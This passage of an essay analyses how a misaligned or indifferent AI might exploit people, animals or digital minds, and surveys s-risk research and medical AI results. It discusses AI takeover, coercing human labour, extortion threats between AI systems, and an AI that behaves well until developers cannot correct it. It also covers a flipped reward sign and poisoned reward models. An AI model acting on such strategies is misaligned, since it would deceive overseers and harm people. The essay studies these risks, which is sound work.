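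Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning on an AI that values symmetry. It might not protect human bodies, even though they are fairly symmetrical, because it could rearrange their atoms into something far more symmetrical. Even if it had a strange idea of symmetry that only humans satisfied, it wouldn't want the humans alive today, because it could clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones. It also wouldn't let its humans wander about, since storing them in a small space would leave room for more. Egg producers, who cared mainly about the number of eggs, ended up treating hens in much the same way.

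If an AI can nearly always find something that suits its purposes better than a human body, it will rarely have a reason to farm people. But if it has a goal that only human bodies satisfy, it would probably keep people in conditions like those of a battery farm, because the goal gives it no reason to provide comfort or freedom. Hens get somewhat better treatment where customers care about them, and for better treatment people would likewise need an AI that cared about them at least a little.

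The claim is most convincing for a superintelligence that can build almost anything physics allows. An AI that had only recently gained power would have to work with existing factories and robots, so a person might be the best tool available for some jobs.

### Trading with ants

People who expect AI to ignore or destroy humanity often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do a great deal that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and that $5 might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. She also estimates that a colony of meat ants, which takes weeks to strip a small carcass, removes about 70 grams of meat a day. That is more than the weight of the crumbs on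 the floor of a small cafeteria, which a human cleaner would charge around $35 an hour to clean.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face the communication barrier that rules out trade with ants. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of the AI's way, which might suit it better than killing them.

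Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, because nobody can build a good robot that small, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. If the relationship between AI and people were roughly like the one between people and ants, she would expect people to remain useful to AI in some niches for a while. But she thinks that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if people and ants could communicate.

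But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and used this to give orders. Beekeepers get honey without talking to bees, and mostly look after them only as well as honey and pollination require. Trade protects the weaker party if it can refuse and leave, or if cooperation yields more than force. After a takeover, people probably couldn't leave, so they would have to rely on being worth more to the AI as willing partners than under force.

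### What comparative advantage does and doesn't promise

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal partners. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The gains come from comparative advantage, meaning which party gives up less of one good to produce another.

Suppose that an AI wants machine parts and also wants someone to inspect its sites. In a day, a robot or a person could do either of the following:

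| | Machine parts | or site inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The robot is far better than the person at both making parts and doing inspections. But it gives up one part for every inspection it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a part. If the person does ten inspections a day, the robot saves a tenth of its day and makes ten more parts, whereas the person would have made only one in that time. Any wage between one and ten parts a day therefore leaves both better off than without the trade.

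The AI will never pay more than ten parts, because its robot can do the inspections itself by making ten fewer parts. The limit in money depends on what the robot costs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and can do the work of someone who earns $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. If it lasts five years, it costs about $16 a day, or perhaps $20 with electricity and repairs. A tenth of its day is then worth $2, so the person can earn at most $2 a day. If food and shelter cost $3 a day, the person can't live on that wage, even though comparative advantage still holds. If the robot's cost fell to $5 a day, the highest possible wage would be 50 cents a day.

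This limit applies only once robots are plentiful. While they are scarce, an hour of a robot's time is worth whatever the robot could earn elsewhere. If a robot could earn $1,000 a day doing something else, the AI would pay up to $100 for the same ten inspections. Human wages might therefore rise steeply before collapsing.

The same calculation applies to an AI that takes workers by force. It pays no wages but has to feed and house its workers, so it loses money on someone who saves it $2 a day and costs $3 to keep. Before giving such workers up, it would try to cut the cost of keeping them, as egg producers did with cages, so forced labour could be harshest shortly before it ended.

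Comparative advantage also applies only if both parties continue to exist and keep what they own. A commenter on the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI can fully replace people at lower cost, it makes more sense to get rid of them and use their food and energy to produce more AI labour. Another participant answers that this is "a very big if", because beating people at a narrowly defined job doesn't amount to replacing them. That is a fair point about a market in which people are still customers, since they may go on paying to watch human athletes or talk to a human therapist. But they can pay only if they have money, and an AI that controlled the world might want neither service.

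A comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the reasonable point that Ricardo's argument works for narrow AI tools but gives people little protection from an AI that can do whole jobs for less than any human could accept. Such an AI would have little reason to keep people working, whether they were free or not.

### Labour before there are enough robots

Until robots are plentiful, the most predictable use an AI could have for people is their labour. In *The industrial explosion*, researchers at the think tank Forethought divide the growth of an AI-run economy into three stages, and people have a large part only in the first. In that stage, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the work, and robot factories reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third, tiny machines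 build almost anything that physics permits.

Binder also expects a boom in human work. If AI that could do all human mental work arrived today, investors would rush to build robots and automated factories, and they would need people to build them. Binder thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom. The economy's total output would take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years.

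By a rough calculation, human labour would stay useful for about a decade. Say that there are 30 million robots after four years, that each replaces one worker, and that the number then doubles every year, which is about how fast Binder thinks a fully automated economy could grow. A little under seven years later there would be 3 billion robots, close to the number of workers in the world today. Binder's figures assume that nobody invents better robots in the meantime, but with AI doing the research somebody probably would, which would shorten the period. A few tasks might take much longer to automate, though, and the AI would want people for those.

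How much of that decade people would spend under AI rule depends on when an AI took over. An AI that seized control early would need people to run the power stations and chip factories that kept it going. A cautious AI would wait until it could manage without people, and would then have little use for their labour.

If an AI that didn't care about people took over early, it could put billions of them to work. Their welfare would depend on whether the AI got more from them by paying or coercing them. A technician who resents the work can ruin a batch of chips without anyone noticing, so the AI might do better by treating technicians well. Force has often worked for jobs that are easy to check, such as digging or carrying, and an AI could watch every worker all the time.

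AI systems can already hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for tasks such as inspecting a shop or collecting a parcel. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the site attracted nearly 600,000 registered workers by March. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

There seems to be much less work than these numbers suggest, and humans post most of it. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined the tasks that searches of the site and a similar marketplace returned on 31 May. Of 779 genuine tasks, 676 were labelled as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots. Those 72 came from 20 account names, and the labels don't prove that an AI was acting on its own. The searches also missed some tasks. Even so, probably few AI agents were looking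 to hire the hundreds of thousands of people offering to work on the site.

The study also recorded what workers had to do or reveal to prove they had done a job. About 37% of the tasks asked for a photograph and 31% for proof of identity, while 19% involved repeated checks. YeckehZaare devised a scale from 0 to 5, on which 56% of tasks scored 4 or 5. Tasks with an agent or bot label scored about the same overall as the others. The labelled tasks seemed to involve repeated checks more than twice as often, but the difference reversed when YeckehZaare removed a single account name. So there is no good evidence yet that AI employers are more intrusive than human ones. Unlike farmed animals, the workers can also turn down any task.

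Some human work will speed up its own replacement, unlike the work of horses, which didn't help anyone design tractors. One AI laboratory offers free plumbing, heating and electrical repairs in three cities and records them with wearable sensors to train robots, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*.

An end to exploitation might not benefit the workers. Binder argues that governments have treated citizens better partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people. An AI with enough robots would not need workers either, so it would have no reason to overwork them, but also no selfish reason to feed them.

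### Experimental subjects

An AI might want to study living people and animals. It could test a virus on them before releasing it, or study how evolved minds behave to predict how aliens it expected to meet would act. Some of this research would need real bodies, at least until the AI understood biology well enough to calculate the results.

Experiments usually need far fewer living beings than farming does. Laboratories use something like 200 million animals a year, about 0.2% of the number of land animals people kill for food. An AI could also store its results, so it would rarely need to repeat a study. It might keep thousands or millions of subjects, but it is hard to see why it would need billions.

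An AI's research subjects could be treated worse than any farm animal. A farmer loses nothing by switching to a painless method that takes no more resources, but a researcher studying how people respond to pain or fear has to cause it. Human laboratories have ethics committees and anaesthetics because some people care what happens to the subjects, whereas an indifferent AI would use an anaesthetic only when pain might spoil the data.

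Living beings could remain useful to an AI as research subjects even after robots had replaced human workers, because a robot can't stand in for the organism being studied. This use would end when the research was complete, or when simulations became accurate enough to replace living bodies.

### Computing with living brain tissue

Energy is a poor reason for an AI to keep people, but information processing is a slightly better one. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and runs on only about 20 watts. An AI that needed enormous amounts of computing might look for a way to use living cells.

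Companies have begun to try this. Cortical Labs, an Australian start-up, grows human nerve cells from stem cells and connects them to silicon chips. Its prototype data centre in Melbourne has 120 units with around 200,000 cells each, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. That is 24 million cells, about a third of the number in a mouse's brain. In August 2026 the company and its partners showed a rack of 20 units in Singapore. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school that grows the cells there, presents the technology as a way to expand AI capacity with much less power. The company's founder says living cells can learn from less data than ordinary AI, and suggests uses in drug discovery, robotics and fraud detection.

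The results so far don't show that living tissue is a better computer. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* notes that the announcement included no measure of how much computing the rack does. Each unit draws about 25 watts, partly because it has to pump fluid, mix gases and control the temperature to keep its cells alive for up to six months. Per cell, that is around half a million times the power a human brain uses. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology is years or decades away from competing with ordinary chips.

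If computing with living brain tissue did succeed, an AI would have little reason to keep whole people for their brains. A person needs a body, sleeps for a third of the day and has thoughts of their own. The AI would do better to grow only the tissue it needed, just as some companies are trying to grow beef without raising cows. Engineers might also design chips that copy whatever makes living cells efficient, as some are already trying to do. The AI would then need living tissue only temporarily.

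The tissue's welfare is the hardest part to judge. A unit has about a fifth as many nerve cells as a honeybee and no body or senses of the usual kind, so there is little reason to think that it suffers. Suffering would be harder to dismiss in a culture with billions of cells, organised more like a brain. An AI that wanted computing power could grow many such cultures, and an indifferent one would not check whether they felt anything.

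### Beings bred for a distorted goal

In all these cases, the AI uses living beings as a means to something else, so a substitute could end the exploitation. But a substitute might not work if training left the AI with a goal that refers to living beings directly, because they would then be the product, as chickens are for farmers.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI kills humanity and then breeds human-like creatures that differ from people about as much as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in something like offices all day, look at reports of what the AI is doing and enthusiastically approve of it. The AI keeps them because their approval satisfies some of its drives.

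Developers reward an AI when people approve of its answers, hoping it will learn to be helpful. It might instead learn to pursue approval for its own sake. People are a poor source of approval because they give it slowly and often change their minds. If the AI had the power, it could breed creatures that approved of everything. Dog breeders have done something a little like this by selecting the friendliest or most appealing dogs.

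If an AI had a distorted goal that only living beings could satisfy, no substitute would be more efficient, so it could keep using them for as long as it existed. The number of beings would be limited only by the resources the AI was willing to devote to them. This makes distorted goals the most serious of the possible reasons for an AI to use living beings, if such goals are at all likely.

But a distorted goal would lead an AI to breed living beings without regard for their welfare only if the goal was specific enough to require them and left their welfare out. If the goal were to get any signal of approval, a recording or a simple program would do, and the AI wouldn't need living beings. If the goal were for real people to approve freely and for good reasons, the AI would have to treat them fairly well. Training does leave models with preferences that nobody intended, such as GPT-4o's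 apparent ranking of lives by country, so the possibility of such a goal can't be dismissed. Most possible distortions seem not to meet both conditions, though nobody has a good way of estimating how often one would.

The creatures would not necessarily suffer, since an AI that wanted approval might find it easiest to breed beings that really were content. But it would be selecting for signs of approval, which may not match what the creatures feel. People who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, and owners often find the resulting snorting charming.

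## How suffering could grow beyond its present scale

The last premise of the exploitation claim is that an AI's use of living beings would cause more suffering than exists today. Most researchers who study how AI could multiply suffering worry more about computers running vast numbers of sentient programs than about farms full of people. Some of the mechanisms they describe would work even if no biological life remained on Earth.

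### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) divides s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) into incidental, agential and natural, a division the Center on Long-Term Risk has adopted. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal, agential suffering is deliberate, and natural suffering, such as that of wild animals, involves no powerful agent. Suffering is also incidental when agents would prefer a painless method but won't make the sacrifices it requires. Factory farming causes incidental suffering, but Baumann doesn't count it as an s-risk because an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

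Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has seen signs of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a huge new source of natural suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and we would not see animals on them from Earth if none had built a civilisation.

Baumann calls all the examples informed guesses and warns that a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. The known scenarios might account for only a small part of the risk.

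### Living bodies and digital minds

A living body needs food, water, air and space, while a program needs hardware and electricity. To illustrate roughly how much this difference matters, suppose that an AI captured the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and used it all for one kind of being.

An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops store about 1% of the sunlight they receive, so feeding one person would take about 10,000 watts of sunlight. A chicken needs roughly 15 watts of food energy, or 1,500 watts of sunlight. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that one star could support 10^25 digital minds, or about 40 watts for each. A chicken has about one four-hundredth as many nerve cells as a person, so a chicken-like program might need only a tenth of a watt.

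| Kind of being | Power for each | Number the Sun could support |
|---|---|---|
| Living person | 10,000 W | 4 × 10^22 |
| Living chicken | 1,500 W | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human-like digital mind | 40 W | 10^25 |
| Chicken-like digital mind | 0.1 W | 4 × 10^27 |

On these assumptions, digital people could outnumber living ones by 250 to one, and digital chickens could outnumber living ones by 15,000 to one. Better ways of making food might narrow these gaps about tenfold. But the calculation overestimates how many living beings could exist, because it counts only their energy needs. For example, the people in the first row would weigh nearly half as much as the Earth.

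With a billionth of the Sun's output, an AI could run 10^16 human-like programs, over a million times the number of people alive today. This is why most scenarios of astronomical suffering concern digital minds. Warnings that AI will farm humanity can blur the distinction between living bodies and programs by describing living victims but using numbers estimated for programs. If programs can't suffer, the last two rows of the table and most of the mechanisms below are irrelevant.

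### Worker programs that feel pain

A superintelligence that expanded into space would need to run factories, design machines and steer probes, and it would probably hand much of this work to simpler programs and robots. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, points out that an AI with no preference against suffering would build workers that suffer if doing so improved performance even slightly.

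It is unclear whether building minds that can suffer would bring any gain. Evolution produced many creatures that feel pain, which weakly suggests that some of the easiest ways to build a capable mind come with the ability to suffer. Pain makes an animal avoid damage even if the animal doesn't understand what damage is. Baumann adds that learning might be more efficient with both negative and positive rewards than with positive ones alone, and that sufficiently complex learning systems might experience the negative ones as suffering.

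The workers might also lack the pleasures that offset pain in other creatures. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while joy leads people to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for fear, but not for joy that helped them gain friends and resources of their own. This argument extends a theory about human emotions far beyond the evidence for it.

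The economist Robin Hanson has argued that digital copies of human brains would spend most of their time working but would generally be happy. Bostrom replies, in effect, that nobody knows whether happy minds are the most productive. If anxious minds were more productive, competition would favour them.

Several things could prevent this kind of suffering:

- Pain may be unnecessary. A thermostat corrects errors without, as far as anyone can tell, minding them, and far more capable control systems might do the same.
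- Suffering may require something quite specific, such as a certain kind of model of oneself, which most worker programs wouldn't need.
- The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving from good states towards better ones. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* leaves open whether this is possible, but doubts that future machines would be altruistic enough to bother.
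- An AI that cared even slightly would choose painless workers if they performed almost as well.

Even an AI that cared strongly about welfare could cause suffering. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor observe that an AI devoted to maximising happiness might take this estimate literally and use workers that suffer rather than spend time designing ones that don't.

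The amount of suffering also depends on what resources an AI has left after pursuing its main goal. Bostrom's paperclip machine would turn nearly everything into paperclips, which feel nothing. A machine whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip could use the rest of its resources for guards, research and contingency plans. Gloor therefore suggests that an AI with easily satisfied goals could cause more suffering than one with unlimited goals. But such an AI might also be easier to bargain with, and could agree to avoid causing suffering in return for very little.

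### Simulations run for research

An AI could also create suffering while gathering information. To predict how people would react to a plan, it might simulate them in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious, put them through various situations and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". To work out how common aliens are and what they want, it might rerun the evolution of life many times. Countless generations of simulated animals would then suffer as they starved or were killed by predators, and removing their pain could make the results less accurate.

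A complete and faithful simulation of life on Earth would contain as much suffering as the original. A thousand such simulations would be an s-risk by almost any definition, even if they used a tiny share of the AI's computers.

But the AI would probably look for shortcuts. A superintelligence might predict people or aliens from general patterns without simulating any of their experiences, just as weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air. The case for mass suffering depends on finer detail both giving better answers and being enough to produce sentience. An AI would also learn less from each additional run. This argument is more reassuring about simulated people than about simulated evolution, where rare accidents may matter and a few runs might leave much uncertain.

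People might also run such simulations for entertainment. Players of today's games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and Sotala and Gloor note that if future opponents were sentient, they could greatly outnumber the players. This could happen without an AI takeover if customers wanted realism and the law didn't protect programs.

### Threats and conflict between AI systems

An AI could use suffering as a threat. Suppose it wants resources held by another AI that cares about suffering. It could threaten to create a trillion minds in agony unless the other AI gives up the resources. Nobody suffers if the threat works, but if it fails, the first AI may carry it out, either to show that its threats are serious or because it committed to doing so in advance. The victims would most likely be programs, since those are easiest to create in large numbers.

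The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that superintelligent systems might fail to reach a settlement that would leave both sides better off, for the same reasons that rational governments sometimes go to war. Each side may hide how strong it is or how much it will endure, and each may be unable to guarantee that it will keep a bargain.

Threatening to hurt people would work as extortion only against an AI that cares whether they suffer. Sotala and Gloor warn that even a modest safety measure, such as giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, could give its rivals a reason to create suffering.

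Suffering inflicted deliberately in conflicts is now the Center's main concern. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes to identify the properties that would make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflicts, find ways to measure them, and test current systems. Spite is an obvious candidate, because a spiteful AI would give up something just to make its opponent worse off. A purely self-interested AI has no reason to carry out a threat that would also hurt itself after the threat has failed, unless doing so helps it later.

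Training could produce spite by accident. An agent with a reputation for revenge may get better treatment from others, so training among competing agents could favour vengefulness. Models may also learn it from human writing, and the guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives vengeful replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example. The Center now studies how spitefulness, sadism and a taste for punishment arise in language models. It treats them as parts of a persona, a set of traits that tend to occur together. Changing the persona might therefore change how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

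The Center's other main programme concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining turns out. For example, an AI might commit to responding to threats against a worthless object as it would to threats against people. An opponent could then threaten the object and get the same concessions, and if the bargaining failed, only the object would be harmed. This works only if the AI really would respond the same way and its opponents believe it.

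The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes plans to turn these ideas into concrete requests to AI companies during 2026. The field is tiny, and the Center was seeking $400,000 to meet its budget for the year. So far the work gives reasons to look for spite in AI systems, but no evidence that a powerful AI would torture anyone to win a dispute.

Threats would matter much less if one AI controlled everything, because it would have no rivals unless it met aliens. An AI known never to give in to threats would also be a poor target. The danger is greatest if several powerful systems with different goals emerge together and at least one cares about suffering.

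### Near misses and the sign error

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that gets one of them by mistake may kill everyone, but hurting people would not be its aim. In a near miss, the developers give an AI goals that do refer to welfare and get nearly everything right, but a small remaining error can make the AI seek what they wanted it to avoid.

This has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People compared possible continuations, a second model learned to score text as they would, and the language model learned to produce text with high scores. Training also penalized text that strayed too far from ordinary English.

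With the scores and the penalty held fixed, the ideal result of this training is a model that writes a text *y* with a probability proportional to

ρ(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where ρ(*y*) is how likely the original model was to write the text, *r*(*y*) is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and two texts are equally natural, but one scores two points higher, the trained model writes the better one about seven times as often. Replace *r* with −*r*, and it writes the worse one seven times as often. It still writes good English, because ρ hasn't changed.

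A programming mistake had this effect by reversing the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, training pushed the model toward low scores while it still wrote natural language. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the process, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

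The output was unpleasant but harmless, and anyone who read a few lines could see the fault. A superintelligence with a reversed goal would be more dangerous and harder to detect if it understood that its developers would correct it and behaved well until they no longer could. Even so, developers would have many chances to notice the error while the system was still weak.

Some errors might be harder to catch. Gloor imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a faulty description of what makes them happy. They could all be miserable while the AI recorded a success. An AI might also copy the wrong part of human morality. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs caused improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI could give such values too much weight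 and spread them across galaxies.

The preferences of present AI systems can be reversed, even though these systems contain no single formula for human values whose sign a programmer could flip. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on reward models, the systems that score answers when developers train a language model. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The reward models then scored harmful answers higher on general questions too. This did not happen in a control experiment where both answers gave sound medical advice and the researchers marked the politer one as better. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs shifted much less. The reward model may therefore be easier to corrupt than the language model that learns from it.

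A corrupted grader can make a model broadly misaligned, as happened in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when researchers trained a model with a grader that rewarded bad advice. In the same study, 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in a model. A model that gives bad medical advice is also still very far from one that tries to create as much suffering as possible.

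People who want to prevent s-risks disagree about whether work on aligning AI with human values would help. Sotala and Gloor expect it to, because hardly anybody wants mass suffering. The Center's later guide expresses more doubt, because slightly better alignment could turn an otherwise indifferent AI into a near miss, one that is almost aligned. Both views could be correct at different stages if the risk rises as developers get closer to alignment and falls once they can achieve it reliably.

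### Yudkowsky's proposal to keep a distance

Yudkowsky responded to this problem in *Hyperexistential separation* by proposing that developers should keep any AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that contained a complete description of human values, *V*, and maximised it would break this rule, because one reversed sign would make it maximise −*V*. An extortionist could also learn from the description which threat would hurt most.

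Developers could add a decoy to an AI's goal in case the goal flipped, but Yudkowsky thinks that this would fail. They would tell the AI that the worst possible event, worse than any torture, is the appearance of a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper. If its goal flipped, the AI would then fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing the code. In his view, the AI would realise that nobody had any reason to print the code except that its own goals mentioned it, so it would leave the decoy out when it designed its successor.

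He prefers to leave out the dangerous information. An early AI wouldn't have a full account of what people value. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, its trainers would label both death and fates worse than death "bad", without ranking them. Reversing its goal might then kill everyone, but the reversed goal wouldn't single out torture.

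Yudkowsky thinks developers can keep an AI's design further from one that would cause maximum suffering than from one that would cause extinction. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, while maximum suffering is a much narrower range of outcomes and therefore easier to stay away from.

The proposal is a poor fit for today's language models, which have learned in great detail from human writing what people find unbearable. Knowing this is different from wanting it, but the models already have the information that Yudkowsky hoped to leave out. Developers also have good reasons to teach an AI what people care about, since an assistant that can't tell a mild inconvenience from agony will make bad decisions. A more practical version of the rule might be to avoid training any system to rank terrible outcomes by severity.

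Gloor suggests a different safeguard: a simpler backup goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. But choosing checks that reliably detect a bad goal is much of the original problem.

### Wild animals on other worlds

Spreading wildlife through space is the main scenario in which biological beings would suffer on an astronomical scale. People, or an AI acting for them, might make other planets habitable or send microbes to start evolution there. They might do it because they love nature or think a living universe is better than a dead one. Unless they also protected the animals, many would suffer from hunger, parasites and predators, as wild animals do on Earth. Baumann classes this suffering as incidental because it would be a side effect of the project.

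If a billion planets each held 10^18 sentient animals, a high estimate for Earth today, there would be 10^27 in total, most of them tiny. In the calculation above, a single star could support more chicken-like programs than that.

A misaligned AI would have little reason to do any of this, because it could get more from a planet by taking it apart. The risk comes mainly from an AI that does what people want, which the Center notes might be especially inclined to spread life without doing much about the suffering in it. Digital worlds might satisfy many people who wanted more life in the universe, but not those who value untouched nature for its own sake. If seeding began with microbes, animals might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve, leaving plenty of time for somebody to intervene.

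### How likely s-risks are

There are very few published probabilities, and none comes from a calculation as explicit as Carlsmith's for AI takeover. Sotala and Gloor give no figure, but they argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, based on possible mechanisms and on precedents, such as slavery and factory farming, in which new technology increased suffering. According to the Center's guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, partly because few agents would want suffering for its own sake and nothing on this scale has ever happened.

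In an online discussion of life under AI rule, one participant put the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance of s-risks at perhaps 1%. The 1% covered any future in which humanity was warped in ways that people would reject on reflection. This definition includes futures without astronomical suffering, but leaves out the suffering of digital minds unconnected to humanity. The 1% was a personal judgement with no derivation.

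Much of the disagreement about how likely s-risks are may come from how the term is defined. Sotala and Gloor's definition can apply even if nearly everybody is happy, so an s-risk in their sense could be fairly likely if programs can suffer and civilisation spreads through space. A future in which a large share of all minds suffer seems much less likely.

The probability that any of the digital scenarios happens also can't be higher than the probability that programs can suffer. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that programs can suffer can't consistently give those scenarios more than 20% together. No comparable evidence sets a minimum, so a precise estimate, whether high or low, would be hard to defend.

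### Shulman's argument that happiness could win

Even a future with astronomical suffering might contain more happiness. Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect this in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Imagine computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and other hardware designed to do the same for pain. Shulman calls them hedonium and dolorium. The argument runs as follows:

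1. Such hardware would produce far more feeling per unit of energy than animals or ordinary computers do, so if a civilisation built much of it, everything else would hardly affect the total.
2. Call the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy *H*, and the pain that dolorium yields *D*. With no reason to expect a difference, assume that *H* = *D*.
3. The balance then depends only on which of the two gets more energy.
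4. Some people want to create happiness, and few want to create suffering. Even weak benevolence should therefore make the total positive.

If a civilisation spent 1% of its energy on hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) and 0.1% on dolorium (the equivalent for suffering), it would create ten times as much happiness as suffering, assuming equal energy produces equally intense pleasure and pain. Pain seems stronger than pleasure, but Shulman argues that evolution made it so because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from mating once. A mind designed from scratch would not need to have the same imbalance.

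A commenter countered that there are far more ways for a body to go wrong than to go right, so pleasure may be inherently harder to produce. Shulman thought this too was a fact about evolved creatures. But the equality of *H* and *D* is only a default assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If dolorium were 20 times as efficient, the civilisation in the example would contain twice as much suffering as happiness.

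Knutsson (2017) doubts that it is meaningful to compare how much pleasure and how much pain a joule can produce. This may be like asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride, when nobody has defined a unit of either. Knutsson adds that even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain were equally efficient to run, the hardware for pain might be easier to build. Efficiency also differs from intensity, because the most efficient hardware might produce a huge number of mild pleasures and no great ones.

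Magnus Vinding questions the assumption of symmetry in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help artificial minds compete, so a competitive future could preserve it. Vinding also denies that happiness in some beings can make up for agony in others who would never accept the exchange. This moral objection would stand even if *H* and *D* were equal.

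Another commenter raised the problem of threats. The amounts of hedonium and dolorium may rise together, because a powerful group that wants to create happiness is a natural target for rivals, who could extort it by threatening to create suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that Shulman's reasoning makes it less likely that suffering will outweigh happiness overall, but they think the possibility of dolorium makes astronomical suffering more likely.

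Shulman's argument also assumes that someone benevolent controls a share of the resources. If an indifferent AI took over, perhaps no one would make hedonium or dolorium. Worker programs and simulations, which Shulman could treat as negligible, might then contain nearly all the feeling in the universe, and the AI would lack even the weak preference for happiness that could make it outweigh suffering.

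## The case for AI that serves human welfare

Most of the suffering described so far would come from AI that was indifferent to welfare or had a distorted idea of it. AI that reliably aimed at what is good for people might do them more good than any earlier invention. People who hope for this tend to combine three claims: AI already helps people, much stronger AI would help far more, and a well-guided superintelligence could prevent catastrophes that nothing else could. The evidence for each claim is very different, and someone can believe that AI helps doctors today without concluding that anyone should build a superintelligence.

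### What AI already does for people

Some of the most striking results concern medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses and challenging one another. In many earlier evaluations, medical AI received a full description of a patient and only had to give the diagnosis. In this study, the AI and the physicians had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decide when they knew enough to make a diagnosis. Each test had an estimated cost, so ordering every test counted against them.

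The AI system MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison on the hardest cases favors the AI, because specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle them and none took part. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and a further gain came from Microsoft's panel. If so, accuracy may keep rising as the models improve. But the patients were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient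 outcomes. A correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Two studies from April 2026 give similar reasons for caution. One, also in *Science*, found that a language model outperformed physicians on several reasoning tasks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praised the research but objected that the press release referred to emergency room decisions, when the model had given second opinions on possible diagnoses and had not managed any patients. The other study found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).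 Doctors need that list most at the start of a case, before they have much information.

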